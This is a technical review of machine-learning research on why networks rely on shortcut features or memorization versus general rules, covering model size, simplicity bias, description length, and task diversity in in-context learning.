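*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) uses both capacity and simplicity to explain why different networks come to represent data in similar ways as they grow. Its *capacity hypothesis* is that bigger models are more likely than smaller ones to converge to a shared representation. The argument assumes that one best representation exists, that there is enough data to identify it, and that training can find it. Small networks may be unable to represent it and so learn different approximations, while large networks can learn the same best representation.

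Ambiguous training data break the assumption of a single best solution, because a larger network can represent both the colour rule and the shape rule. Huh and colleagues address the general problem of multiple solutions with a second proposal, the *simplicity bias hypothesis*. It states that deep networks favour simple fits and that "the bigger the model, the stronger the bias", so larger models should end up with a smaller set of solutions. (A third hypothesis attributes convergence to training on many tasks at once.)

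The paper cites Valle Pérez and colleagues, among others, to support the first half of the simplicity bias hypothesis, and illustrates the second half with a diagram. But Valle Pérez and colleagues concluded that the number of parameters should not significantly affect the bias once a network can represent every function. The second half is therefore an assumption, and the studies of depth support it only for some activation functions and some measures of simplicity.

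Huh and colleagues tested whether networks converge by checking whether 78 image models agreed on which pictures were most similar to each other. Models that did well on more tasks agreed more. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with image models when the two saw matching captions and pictures, although the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. The image models differed in architecture, training data and objective, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size, and it doesn't measure simplicity. Networks could converge because they all prefer simple rules, because they have all seen similar data, or because they all rely on the same shortcut, in which case larger models would agree with each other and still be wrong.

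## Bird photographs with misleading backgrounds: when larger networks rely on shortcuts

A network with enough capacity can use a shortcut feature for most of its training examples and memorize the few that contradict it. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found signs of this in large networks on two image datasets, where test errors on the rare types of example rose with network size.

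The first dataset, Waterbirds, consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of water or forest. Most water birds appear on water and most land birds on land, so a network can usually classify the bird correctly from the background alone. Water birds on land make up only about 1% of the training pictures. The second dataset, CelebA, contains photographs of faces, and the task is to recognize blonde hair. The rare group is blonde men.

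Sagawa and colleagues sorted the pictures into four groups by label and shortcut, and recorded the *worst-group error*, the highest error rate among these groups. They trained with *reweighting*, which gives each group the same total influence on training however few pictures it has. For Waterbirds, they froze an 18-layer network already trained on ImageNet, passed its output through a layer of random ReLU units, and trained only the output weights. They varied the number of random units from 1 to 10,000. For CelebA, they trained a whole 10-layer network and varied its width by a factor of 96.

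| Worst-group error on new pictures | Best small network | Networks that fit every training picture |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, reweighted | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |
| Waterbirds, plain training | about 44% | about 44% |
| CelebA, reweighted | 25.6% | over 60% |
| CelebA, plain training | over 50% | over 50% |

The average error fell as the networks grew, so someone who looked only at the average would have chosen the largest one. The best small networks misclassified some of the rare training pictures (17.7% of the worst group on Waterbirds). The large networks classified all of them correctly but misclassified many new pictures of the same kind, which suggests that they memorized the rare training pictures.

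Under plain training, the worst-group error was high at every network size, so size did not cause the reliance on the shortcut. Reweighting helped the small networks, but extra capacity removed that benefit.

This explains why a later study could reach an apparently opposite conclusion. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) varied the width and depth of several image networks and a language model under plain training, and found that larger networks did no worse on the worst group. As size increased, worst-group performance stayed about the same for networks trained from scratch and improved for pretrained networks on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. On Waterbirds, a pretrained 152-layer network had about 18% lower worst-group error than an 18-layer one.

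*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) also reports that larger size often helps pretrained models. When the labels were balanced during further training, worst-group accuracy rose with model size by up to 12% in models that fitted all their training data and by up to 40% in models that did not.

### The cost of memorizing the exceptions

To explain why a larger network can do worse, Sagawa and colleagues analysed a linear classifier whose input for each picture is one number describing the bird, one describing the background, and a list of $N$ random numbers that differs from picture to picture. A larger $N$ represents a larger network. When $N$ is large, the lists of different pictures are almost at right angles to each other, so adding weight along one picture's list changes the output for that picture and hardly any other. This amounts to memorizing the picture.

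If $N$ is large enough to fit every example, long training with the usual classification loss turns the weights towards the solution with the smallest sum of squares that gets every example right by a fixed margin. With labels $y_i = \pm 1$, this is

$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every example } i.$$

A solution that uses only the background has to memorize the exceptions. One that uses only the bird has to memorize the pictures in which the bird is hard to recognize. If there are $n$ pictures, $n_{\min}$ of them exceptions, and each list has squared length $\sigma^2$, the costs satisfy

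$$\|w_{\text{background}}\|^2 \le c_1 + \frac{c_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{bird}}\|^2 \ge \frac{c_3\, n}{\sigma^2},$$

where the $c$'s are constants. The first cost grows with the number of exceptions and the second with the size of the whole dataset.

For example, take 1,000 pictures, 50 of them exceptions, with $\sigma^2 = 1$. The background number is $+1$ or $-1$, and the bird number is the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A weight of 1 on the background gives every ordinary picture the required margin. Each exception gets $-1$ when it needs $+1$, so its own list must supply 2, which adds 4 to the total squared weight. The total is $1 + 50 \times 4 = 201$, and adjusting the weights slightly lowers it to about 191. The smallest total using only the bird is about 463, because noise leaves roughly two thirds of the pictures short of the margin.

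| Exceptions among 1,000 pictures | Background only | Bird only, noise 1 | Bird only, noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 191 | 463 | 79 |
| 200 | 640 | 463 | 79 |

Relying on the shortcut takes smaller weights than relying on the bird only when exceptions are rare and the bird is hard to recognize. With noise of 1, the two solutions need equally large weights at about 13% exceptions. The proof by Sagawa and colleagues also covers solutions that combine both features. It shows that the worst-group error is at least two thirds for large enough $N$, but under strict conditions that include at most one exception in about 2,000 pictures. With the same share of exceptions but without the random lists, the reweighted classifier's worst-group error can stay below one quarter.

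The classifier without lists does better because it can't memorize the exceptions. If it used the background, it would get them wrong, and reweighting makes those errors count as much as errors on all the ordinary pictures. A classifier with long lists gets every training example right, and the minimization above contains no example weights, so reweighting doesn't change where training ends.

Simulations with 3,000 examples supported the idea that larger networks do worse when most backgrounds match the label and the background is more informative than the bird. When 90% of the backgrounds matched the label and the noise in the bird's features had 100 times the variance of the noise in the background's, the best worst-group error under reweighting was 28.5%, from a small network, while very large networks levelled off at about 55%. When the researchers replaced the background with noise,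 a large network did best. Larger networks also did better when half of the backgrounds contradicted the label, or when the background was less informative than the bird.

This suggests discarding ordinary pictures until all groups are the same size, although that seems wasteful. In the example, this leaves 50 ordinary pictures and 50 exceptions. The background no longer predicts the label, so a solution that ignores the bird must memorize all 100 pictures, at a cost of 100, while one that uses the bird costs about 47. When Sagawa and colleagues did this on CelebA, they kept only 3.4% of the training data, and a large network reached a worst-group error of 15.1%. The best small network, trained on all the data with reweighting, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and about the same average error. A much stronger penalty on the weights also helped large reweighted networks by preventing them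 from fitting every example, although a small network still did better on CelebA.

The calculation may also explain why larger pretrained models do better. They have more capacity, but pretraining on other pictures may also give them a clearer representation of birds, which corresponds to moving from the third column of the table to the fourth. The experiments above don't separate these two effects.

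### Very wide networks with frozen features

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied what happens when a random layer like the one used for Waterbirds becomes much wider than the number of examples. They started from linear regression, where a penalty on squared weights is enough to make the model rely on a shortcut. Suppose one number describes the bird and another describes the background, the two have a correlation of 0.9, and the target equals the bird number. Given plenty of data and no penalty, regression puts a weight of 1 on the bird and 0 on the background. A penalty of 0.1 changes the weights to 0.725 and 0.225, because splitting the weight between the two numbers gives a smaller sum of squares.

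They then proved that a very wide random layer with no penalty gives nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a penalty. For $n$ examples with $d$ numbers for each of the two features, $p$ random units and an added penalty $\lambda$, the equivalent penalty is

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2 r d}{n} + \frac{2 d\,\lambda}{\mu_1^2\, p}.$$

Here $\mu_1$ measures the linear part of the units' response, and $r$ is the strength of the nonlinear part relative to it. With $\lambda = 0$, only the first term remains. It is positive for any nonlinear unit, so the network can still rely on the shortcut. But it doesn't contain $p$, so once a network is in this range, widening it further should make no difference. The levelling off in the earlier simulations fits this prediction, although those simulations used a different loss and a different kind of unit. For a fixed number of inputs, more examples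 shrink the first term.

Bombari and Mondelli also proved that, with enough data, the penalty that minimizes error on ordinary test data lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the shortcut. Backgrounds help predict labels when new pictures resemble the training pictures, so tuning the penalty for ordinary accuracy can increase this reliance. The proof covers frozen random features, so it doesn't apply to networks whose hidden layer could learn to represent birds better.

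### Simple features without any exceptions

Networks can also ignore a useful feature when there is nothing to memorize. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly but differed in simplicity. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces the best boundary between the classes needs. The simplest feature needed one piece. The others arranged the two classes in five or seven alternating bands, which need four or six pieces.

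To find out which features a network used, researchers shuffled the values of one feature among the examples so that it no longer predicted the label. Shuffling the simplest feature reduced the accuracy of fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks to chance. Shuffling all the others had no effect, even in a network with 2,000 hidden units and a dataset with 249 complex features and one simple one. When four standard image networks were trained on pictures that stacked a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck, they used only the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

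The preference persisted in a test where the simple feature was right 95% of the time and each seven-band feature was always right. Networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 to 300 units still relied on the simple feature alone and classified about 95% of new examples correctly. They fitted more than 98% of the training examples, so they had probably memorized most of the exceptions. The memorization account doesn't predict this, because a network that used a seven-band feature would have had nothing to memorize. A network must therefore also be less likely to use a feature that takes many units to represent. Sagawa and colleagues left this effect out of their model, and noted that the intended feature might be more complex in practice.

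Width made little difference in these tests. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, including hidden layers much wider than the input. When such a network can use either a one-cut feature or a three-band feature, the weights on the one-cut feature end up larger by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extended this to infinite width. In the feature-learning regime, they assume that one feature separates the classes with a single cut, that the others can't, and that the features vary independently within each class. If training converges, every unit in the final network depends only on the one-cut feature, no matter how many other features could also separate the classes. Their theorem for lazy training covers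 only one dataset, in which the simple feature takes values at least seven times as large as the others. Its scale alone gives it an advantage, as in the linear model of red squares and blue circles.

Another experiment used Waterbirds to train a layer of 100 hidden units on the 2,048 outputs of a frozen, pretrained 50-layer network. In the feature-learning regime, three directions in those outputs almost determined the predictions. Replacing the rest of a picture's outputs with those from another picture lowered accuracy only from 91.9% to 91.5%. Under lazy training, six directions were enough, and the same replacement lowered accuracy from 90.5% to 89.7%. Predictions therefore depended on few directions under lazy training too, but the test doesn't show whether those directions represent birds or backgrounds.

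### When extra capacity favours the shortcut

Extra capacity makes a network more likely to rely on a shortcut when it lets the network fit every training example, exceptions to the shortcut are rare, and the shortcut is easier to detect than the intended feature. In the experiments above, it made a visible difference only when reweighting steered smaller networks away from the shortcut. Larger networks did as well as smaller ones or better when the groups were equal in size, and often when training started from pretrained weights.

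Making groups equal in size doesn't remove every effect of simplicity bias. Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, combined an easy pair of image classes and a hard pair into one task, with equal numbers of each and no shortcut between them. An 18-layer network fitted all the training pictures, but the gap in its accuracy on new pictures between the two pairs was larger than when it was trained on each pair separately. The size of this effect depended on the architecture, the training time and the number of parameters.

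The experiments on width also don't separate the effect of capacity from the effect of how strongly the networks learn features. The Waterbirds networks in the 2020 study had frozen hidden layers, so they couldn't learn new features at any width. The CelebA networks trained at a single learning rate, and Pham and colleagues kept their settings fixed within each series of sizes. Under μP, the features would change by a similar amount at every width, and the same comparison could give different results.

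When the training data are fully ambiguous, the memorization account gives no reason to expect larger networks to favour the shortcut. If every A is a red square and every B is a blue circle, colour and shape both classify every example correctly, so there are no exceptions to memorize. The choice then depends on how easily the network can represent each feature. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, networks of every size they tried relied on the simplest feature.

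## Coloured digits: how the amount of data changes the preferred feature

A larger Waterbirds training set contains more pictures of water birds on land, and a rule based on the background gets each of them wrong. The rule stays as simple as before, but it makes more mistakes in total. Marty and colleagues use this to explain why a network may stop relying on a shortcut as its training set grows. They model the network as a learner that looks for the shortest description of its training labels, which statisticians call the *minimum description length* principle.

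Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the pictures, but only the sender has the labels. The sender first transmits a rule $p$, which gives a probability for each possible label and takes $L(p)$ bits to describe. The sender then transmits the labels, using the rule's predictions to shorten them. With an efficient code, a label to which the rule gave probability $q$ takes $-\log_2 q$ bits. That is one bit if the rule could only guess between two labels, 0.014 bits if it gave the right label a probability of 0.99, and 6.6 bits if it gave it 0.01. The total for $N$ examples is

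$$L(p) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \text{or on average} \qquad L(p) + N\,\big[H + D(p)\big].$$

Here $H$ is the randomness in the labels that no rule could predict, and $D(p)$ is the number of bits per example that $p$ wastes because it predicts less well than the best possible rule. $H$ is the same for every rule, so the learner in effect minimizes $L(p) + N\,D(p)$. For each rule this is a straight line in $N$, which starts at $L(p)$ and rises with slope $D(p)$. With few examples the rule with the shortest description gives the lowest total, and with enough examples the rule that wastes the least does. A complex rule overtakes a simple one at

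$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}} - D_{\text{complex}}}.$$

Suppose the task is to classify coloured pictures of digits that also carry watermarks, small marks that help predict the labels in this dataset but not in others. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Rule | Bits to describe | Bits wasted per example | Total at $N$ = 1,000 | $N$ = 10,000 | $N$ = 100,000 |
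|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 | 0.5 | **600** | 5,100 | 50,100 |
| Digit shape | 1,100 | 0.1 | 1,200 | **2,100** | 11,100 |
| Memorized watermarks | 5,100 | 0 | 5,100 | 5,100 | **5,100** |

If the labels contain no randomness, a rule that wastes 0.5 bits per label is right about 89% of the time, and one that wastes 0.1 bits is right about 98.7% of the time. The learner uses colour up to $N = 2{,}500$, shape from there to $N = 40{,}000$, and watermarks beyond that. If shape took more than 4,100 bits to describe, the learner would go straight from colour to watermarks. With fewer than 200 examples, sending each label at one bit would take fewer bits than using any rule, which is why Marty and colleagues call memorization the rational solution when data are scarce.

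The formula also covers data that are almost ambiguous. If shape is always right and colour is wrong once in 1,000 examples, using colour takes only about 0.011 extra bits per example, and the learner needs about 88,000 examples, including about 88 exceptions, before it switches to shape. If the data are fully ambiguous, the two lines are parallel and the learner never switches. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result for gradient training. In its nonlinear model, a simple spurious feature suppresses a more complex one whenever the spurious feature's correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

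### Measuring the cost of a rule

Describing a network's rule by listing its weights would take far too many bits. A million weights at 32 bits each take 32 million bits, while the 60,000 training labels of MNIST take only 199,000 bits without any model. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, avoided sending the weights by using *prequential coding*. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits a first block of labels, both train on it in the same way, and the trained network's predictions shorten the code for the next block. After the last block, the receiver can reproduce the sender's network exactly. Encoding the MNIST labels this way took about 4,100 bits, with a network that classified 99.5% of new digits correctly.

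The early blocks take more bits than they would if the fully trained network encoded them. Marty and colleagues use the sum of these extra bits to measure the rule's complexity. Suppose a network needs 1 bit per label for the first 100 labels, 0.5 bits for the next 900 and 0.1 bits after that. The extra bits are $100 \times 0.9 + 900 \times 0.4 = 450$. To measure the complexity of one feature, they trained networks on pictures with all the other features shuffled. They also treated partly trained networks as candidate rules, because a network can learn the rough outlines of digits before the details of handwriting.

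In this sense, a rule is simple if the network can learn it from few examples. This avoids the problem that description length depends on the language, since the network and its training procedure serve as the language. But the theory doesn't explain why colour is easier to learn than shape. It takes how quickly the network learns each feature alone as an input, and predicts what happens when the features compete.

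The estimate has weaknesses. Until recently, researchers had only an informal argument for using the extra bits to estimate a rule's description length. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, prove that the expected number of extra bits is at least the description length of the trained weights, in a sense that depends on the training algorithm. So the estimate may be too high, but on average it isn't too low. The proof assumes that the network fits nearly all of its training labels, which isn't true of a network that uses the right feature when the labels are noisy. Qiu, Finzi and Zheng (2026), in *Requential Coding*, also point out that prequential codes become long when the data are very random, because they record the exact data however little the network learns. Subtracting the bits that the final network would need removes some of this excess, but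 perhaps not all.

### The experiment

Marty and colleagues used 280,000 handwritten digits, and their networks had to decide whether each digit was 5 or higher. The pictures came from two artificial sources, or *environments*. Low digits were green and high digits red in one environment, and the colours were reversed in the other. Each picture also had a watermark, a pattern of 32 black or white pixels in its last column, and each environment had its own set of patterns. A watermark alone does not predict the label, but it identifies the environment and therefore which colour marks high digits. A network that memorized all the patterns could combine them with colour to predict every label.

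They tested the two switches in separate settings:

- *Colour against digit shape.* Three quarters of the pictures came from one environment, so colour predicted 75% of the labels. Shape predicted all of them, and there were no watermarks.
- *Digit shape against watermarks.* The two environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, which limited shape to 85%, and coloured the digits according to the flipped labels. Watermark and colour together therefore predicted every label, but only for a network that had learned 50 patterns from each environment.

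The researchers trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units from scratch on random subsets of different sizes. To find out which features each network used, they applied the same kind of shuffling test as Shah and colleagues. The observed switching point was the training-set size at which shuffling the new feature began to reduce performance more than shuffling the old one.

Across all versions of the task, the networks switched features close to where the theory predicted, with a Pearson correlation of 0.976 between predicted and observed switching points. As expected, networks gave up colour sooner when it was less reliable, and they turned to watermarks sooner when shape was less reliable and later when there were more patterns to learn. The main discrepancy was that the theory predicts an abrupt switch, while the networks changed gradually and used both features near the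 switching point.

Marty and colleagues acknowledge that their candidate rules rely on separate features, some of which predict the label perfectly. Real tasks usually have many partly predictive features that interact, and the shortest description may combine several of them. They also used only small, fully connected networks and simple pictures, because training a new network for every point on every learning curve takes a lot of compute.

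A larger training set also usually means more training steps, because each pass through the data takes more of them. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), a network trained on coloured digits learned the colour quickly at first, and the digit became dominant only later. Some of the effect that Marty and colleagues attribute to the amount of data may therefore come from longer training.

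### Too little data and too much

Shape is the only one of the three features that would still work in a new environment with different colours and unfamiliar watermarks. The theory therefore predicts that a network learns a rule that generalizes only within a range of training-set sizes. With less data it relies on colour, and with more it relies on watermarks. In the second setting, as predicted, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate sizes and then fell. More data can thus make a network less accurate on unfamiliar pictures while improving its accuracy on familiar ones. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the data can act as regularization.

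The lower end of the range exists only if the robust feature predicts the training labels better than the shortcut does. In the linear model of Sagawa and colleagues, the bird could be so hard to recognize that the background predicted the label better. More pictures of the same kind would then only increase the model's reliance on the background, while more varied environments would reduce it.

Anything that shortens the description of the robust feature also reduces the amount of data needed for the learner to prefer it. Marty and colleagues suggest that this is one benefit of pretraining. In the invented example, if pretraining cut the description of the shape rule from 1,100 bits to 300, the learner would switch from colour to shape at 500 examples instead of 2,500. In the theory, width and depth can matter only by changing these description lengths. If a larger network learned shapes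 from fewer examples, it would switch from colour to shape sooner, but if it also memorized watermarks more easily, it would switch from shape to watermarks sooner too. The experiments used a single network size, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

### Rules in layers

In the coloured-digit experiment, one rule replaces another, but rules can also build on each other, as the rules for forming sentences build on those for forming words. Favero (2025) studied this case in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, using strings from an artificial grammar. Each string starts from one hidden symbol at the top level. Every symbol produces a pair of symbols on the level below, chosen at random from three pairs that no other symbol can produce. After five levels, this gives a visible string of 32 symbols. With 16 symbols available at each level, the grammar can produce about $10^{16}$ strings.

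The three pairs that belong to a symbol are synonyms, because swapping one for another changes nothing at the higher levels. A network that recognized the hidden symbol regardless of which pair expressed it would have learned an abstract feature. The first-level rules determine which visible symbols can be neighbours, and the fifth-level rules connect the two halves of the string.

Favero trained a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to restore corrupted examples and can then generate new ones from noise. With 1,024 training strings, the model learned the rules of levels one, two and three in order. Its errors at levels four and five fell only when it began to copy its training strings, which obey every rule. Learning all five levels would take about 10,000 strings, a figure calculated from the theory rather than measured in a training run.

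To restore a corrupted symbol, the network has to learn which other parts of the string help to predict it. Parts that are further away in the grammar help less, because each level in between adds another random choice of synonym. With $v$ symbols per level and $m$ synonyms per symbol, the typical correlation between a visible symbol and a hidden pair that it is related to only through level $\ell$ is about

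$$C_\ell \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{v^3 m^{\ell+2}}}, \qquad \text{while } P \text{ examples measure it with an error of about} \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{v^2 m P}}.$$

The correlation becomes detectable when the error falls below it, which happens at about

$$P_\ell \approx v\, m^{\ell+1}.$$

Each level weakens the correlation by a factor of $\sqrt m$. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, each level needs $m$ times as many examples as the one below. For $v = 16$ and $m = 3$, the formula gives about 430 examples for level two, 1,300 for level three, 3,900 for level four and 11,700 for level five. These figures are rough, since the model learned level three from slightly fewer than 1,300 examples. The first level is easier, because there are only 48 valid pairs to memorize.

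The calculation assumes that the network has already learned the lower levels. Synonyms appear in the same contexts, so a network can group them by context, much as word2vec places words with similar neighbours close together. Once it has grouped the pairs at one level, it can detect correlations with the hidden symbols instead of with every visible combination that could express them.

Other runs varied the amount of data. With three levels and four synonyms, the formula gives 4,096 examples. Models trained on 256 or 1,024 strings produced valid strings only by copying, while those trained on 4,096 or 16,384 produced valid new strings before they copied any. In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) also found that as the training set grew, the network's internal activity became insensitive to the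 choice of synonym at higher and higher levels. So in this task, more data did produce more abstract features.

The model trained on 1,024 strings had about 700 million weights, and the researchers used μP to let its features change. Limited capacity therefore doesn't explain why it stopped at level three. More data also helps by giving the network longer to learn before it starts to memorize. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) found that the number of training steps before image and text models began copying their training data grew roughly in proportion to dataset size.

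The description-length account leads to a similar conclusion. A weak correlation saves bits roughly in proportion to its square, so each level of the grammar saves about a third as many bits per example as the level below. If the rules of each level take about as many bits to describe, each level needs about three times as many examples as the one below to be worth describing. Unlike the colour rule, the lower levels of the grammar remain useful after the network has learned the higher ones. The grammar also contains no shortcut that competes with the higher-level rules, so these experiments don't show whether more data would make a network prefer an abstract feature over a simpler one that predicts equally well.

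Natural text showed a similar progression. Favero trained a diffusion model with about 165 million weights on web pages and sampled from it during training. After about $10^8$ tokens it produced strings of unrelated words, after $10^9$ it combined words plausibly over short stretches, and after $10^{10}$ its passages stayed coherent for longer. The model saw each page only once, so the amount of data and the number of training steps increased together, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

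## Many tasks instead of few: how varied data favours general rules

In the coloured-digit experiment, networks began relying on memorized watermarks later when there were more patterns to learn. The variety of a training set therefore matters as well as its size. A million examples can come from ten problems or ten thousand, and the number of different problems is the data's *task diversity*.

The clearest evidence comes from *in-context learning*, in which a trained transformer solves a problem from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on artificial tasks, each defined by a hidden list $w$ of eight numbers. A prompt gave up to 16 examples, each with eight random inputs $x$ and the result $y = w \cdot x$ plus noise,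 and the network had to predict each $y$ from the examples before it.

The researchers drew a fixed pool of tasks and made every training prompt from a task in the pool, with fresh inputs and noise. A standard run used 128 million prompts, which is 2 million per task for a pool of 64 tasks and about 7,800 per task for a pool of 16,384.

### Recalling a task or solving it

A network can do well on such prompts by recalling the pool. It compares the examples in the prompt with every stored task $w^{(i)}$ and averages the tasks, giving more weight to those that fit:

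$$w_{\text{recall}} = \sum_i p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. It can also ignore the pool and solve each problem by *ridge regression*, which fits the examples while keeping $w$ small. If $X$ is the table of inputs in the prompt and $y$ the list of results, the ridge solution is $(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$.

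The two strategies differ on new tasks. Suppose $w$ is a single number, the pool contains only the tasks $w = 1$ and $w = 3$, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.25. A new task has $w = 1.8$, and every example in the prompt has input 1 and result 1.8. After one example, recall estimates 1.34 and ridge regression 1.44. After 16 examples, recall estimates 1.00 and ridge regression 1.77. Extra examples move recall's estimate closer to the nearest task in the pool, not to the new task.

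Recalling tasks from the training pool gives the lowest possible training loss, because every training prompt comes from that pool. A network that minimized this loss perfectly would recall tasks however large the pool was. Raventós and colleagues found that their networks relied on recall for pools of up to about 64 tasks, and did badly on new tasks. With larger pools, the networks' predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, even though recall would have given a lower training loss.

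To find where the change happens, the researchers kept the pool of tasks fixed and trained on more prompts. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, extra prompts eventually made the networks' predictions more like recall. Above the threshold, extra prompts made them more like ridge regression, so more data about the same tasks improved performance on new ones. The threshold was the same with larger batches and longer training. Recall still did much worse than ridge regression on new tasks at this pool size, so the networks were not simply recalling from a denser pool.

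The threshold rose only moderately as the problems became harder, from about 16,000 tasks for lists of 8 numbers to 33,000 for lists of 16 and 66,000 for lists of 32. By contrast, the number of tasks needed to cover the possibilities densely grows exponentially with the length of the list.

### Complexity against accuracy

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch as a trade between how accurate a strategy is and how complex it is. After $N$ training steps, they model the odds of recall against the general strategy as

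$$\ln\frac{P(\text{recall})}{P(\text{general})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{recall}}^{\,\beta} - K_{\text{general}}^{\,\beta}\big).$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the amount by which recall lowers the training loss, and each $K$ is the complexity of a strategy, estimated by compressing the code and data needed to run it. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the formula to the networks' predictions. Like the description-length formula of Marty and colleagues, this one favours the simpler strategy early and recall, the more complex one, later.

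Recall has to store every task, so its complexity grows with the pool, while that of ridge regression stays fixed. A large pool also resembles the full range of possible tasks, so recall gains less accuracy from it. Both effects delay the switch to recall, which happens when the odds are even:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{recall}}^{\,\beta} - K_{\text{general}}^{\,\beta}\big)}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

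If $\alpha$ were one half, doubling the fraction in the brackets would quadruple the time to the switch. In experiments, this time grew faster than the number of tasks. The formula also accounts for networks that solve new tasks early in training and later lose the ability, a pattern Raventós and colleagues had seen below their threshold.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, a classification task and a task of guessing the contents of urns from the balls drawn. The formula matched the networks' predictions closely, with an average $R^2$ of 0.97 for regression, where 1 is a perfect match. But the researchers had to know the two competing strategies in advance, and the theory doesn't predict the three constants.

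Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derived a version with no fitted constants. Each training document is generated from one of $D$ topics. A topic is a list of probabilities for the $K$ words of the vocabulary, and each word in the document is drawn independently from that list. The general strategy is to predict the next word from how often each word has appeared so far in the document. If a word has appeared 4 times among the first 10 and the vocabulary has 32 words, its predicted probability is $(4+1)/(10+32)$, or about 12%. A model using the specialised strategy learns the list of topics, works out which one the document came from and predicts with that topic's probabilities.

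Learning the topics means estimating $D(K-1)$ numbers. With $N$ documents of $T$ words, the best possible learner has an average extra loss per word of about

$$\frac{D(K-1)}{2NT}.$$

With 512 topics, a vocabulary of 32 words and documents of 128 words, the specialised strategy requires estimating 15,872 numbers, and its extra loss falls to 0.05 after 1,240 documents. The general strategy belongs to a family of rules with $K^2 = 1{,}024$ adjustable numbers, however many topics there are, so a network can learn it from fewer documents. More documents therefore push a network towards the specialised strategy, while more topics delay it. Small transformers behaved as predicted in both cases, and their loss on new topics rose as they specialised.

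A network can use both strategies. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences such as the rolls of biased dice. For a die from training, the networks' internal activity was a blend of directions, each representing one training die. For a new die, the networks relied on other directions, nearly at right angles to the first set, which appeared only when the training data contained enough different dice.

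#### Does the threshold last?

Researchers disagree about whether a network above the threshold stays general. Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller transformer for up to two million steps and saw no return to recall above its threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards recall even with many tasks, which suggests that networks above the threshold may still switch to recall, but take longer than the training run to do so. Cagnetta and Christensen argue that a sufficiently expressive network must eventually specialise, given unlimited data and training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes that the network never starts to memorise above some critical level of diversity.

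Network capacity may explain part of the disagreement. Lu and colleagues found a sharp and lasting transition in a simplified transformer, and *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that this kind of transition remains when the training tasks have more structure. But Cagnetta and Christensen point out that the simplified transformer cannot represent the specialised strategy exactly, so it cannot switch back to that strategy.

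The training regime also affects how much performance on the training tasks suffers as variety increases. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) divides 1.2 million prompts among 24 to 192 tasks, so adding tasks leaves fewer prompts for each. As the number of tasks grew, a kernel method improved on new tasks but got worse on the training tasks. A learner that could change its features also improved on new tasks, with little loss on the training tasks.

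### The same facts in more settings

Variety also matters when a network has to memorize something. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained transformers on artificial texts that each contained one of 100 facts. A fact was a pair of symbols, like a name and a birthplace, and the network had to produce the second after seeing the first. The rest of the text came from one of ten templates, which could differ in where the two symbols appeared and in the random process that generated the filler. Every fact appeared about equally often, but the researchers varied the number of templates it appeared in from one to nine. They then tested each fact in templates where the network had never seen it.

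When a fact appears only in template 3, "this name goes with this town" and "this name goes with this town in template 3" fit the training data equally well. The first, more general rule fits the data perfectly however many templates there are, so having few templates can only affect whether training finds it.

All the networks learned to recall the facts in familiar templates. They failed in new templates when each fact had appeared in only one or two templates and the positions of the facts varied between templates. When every template put the facts in the same positions, low diversity only delayed learning slightly. After 3,000 training steps, networks trained on an intermediate number of templates did best, and those trained on the most varied data caught up only with longer training.

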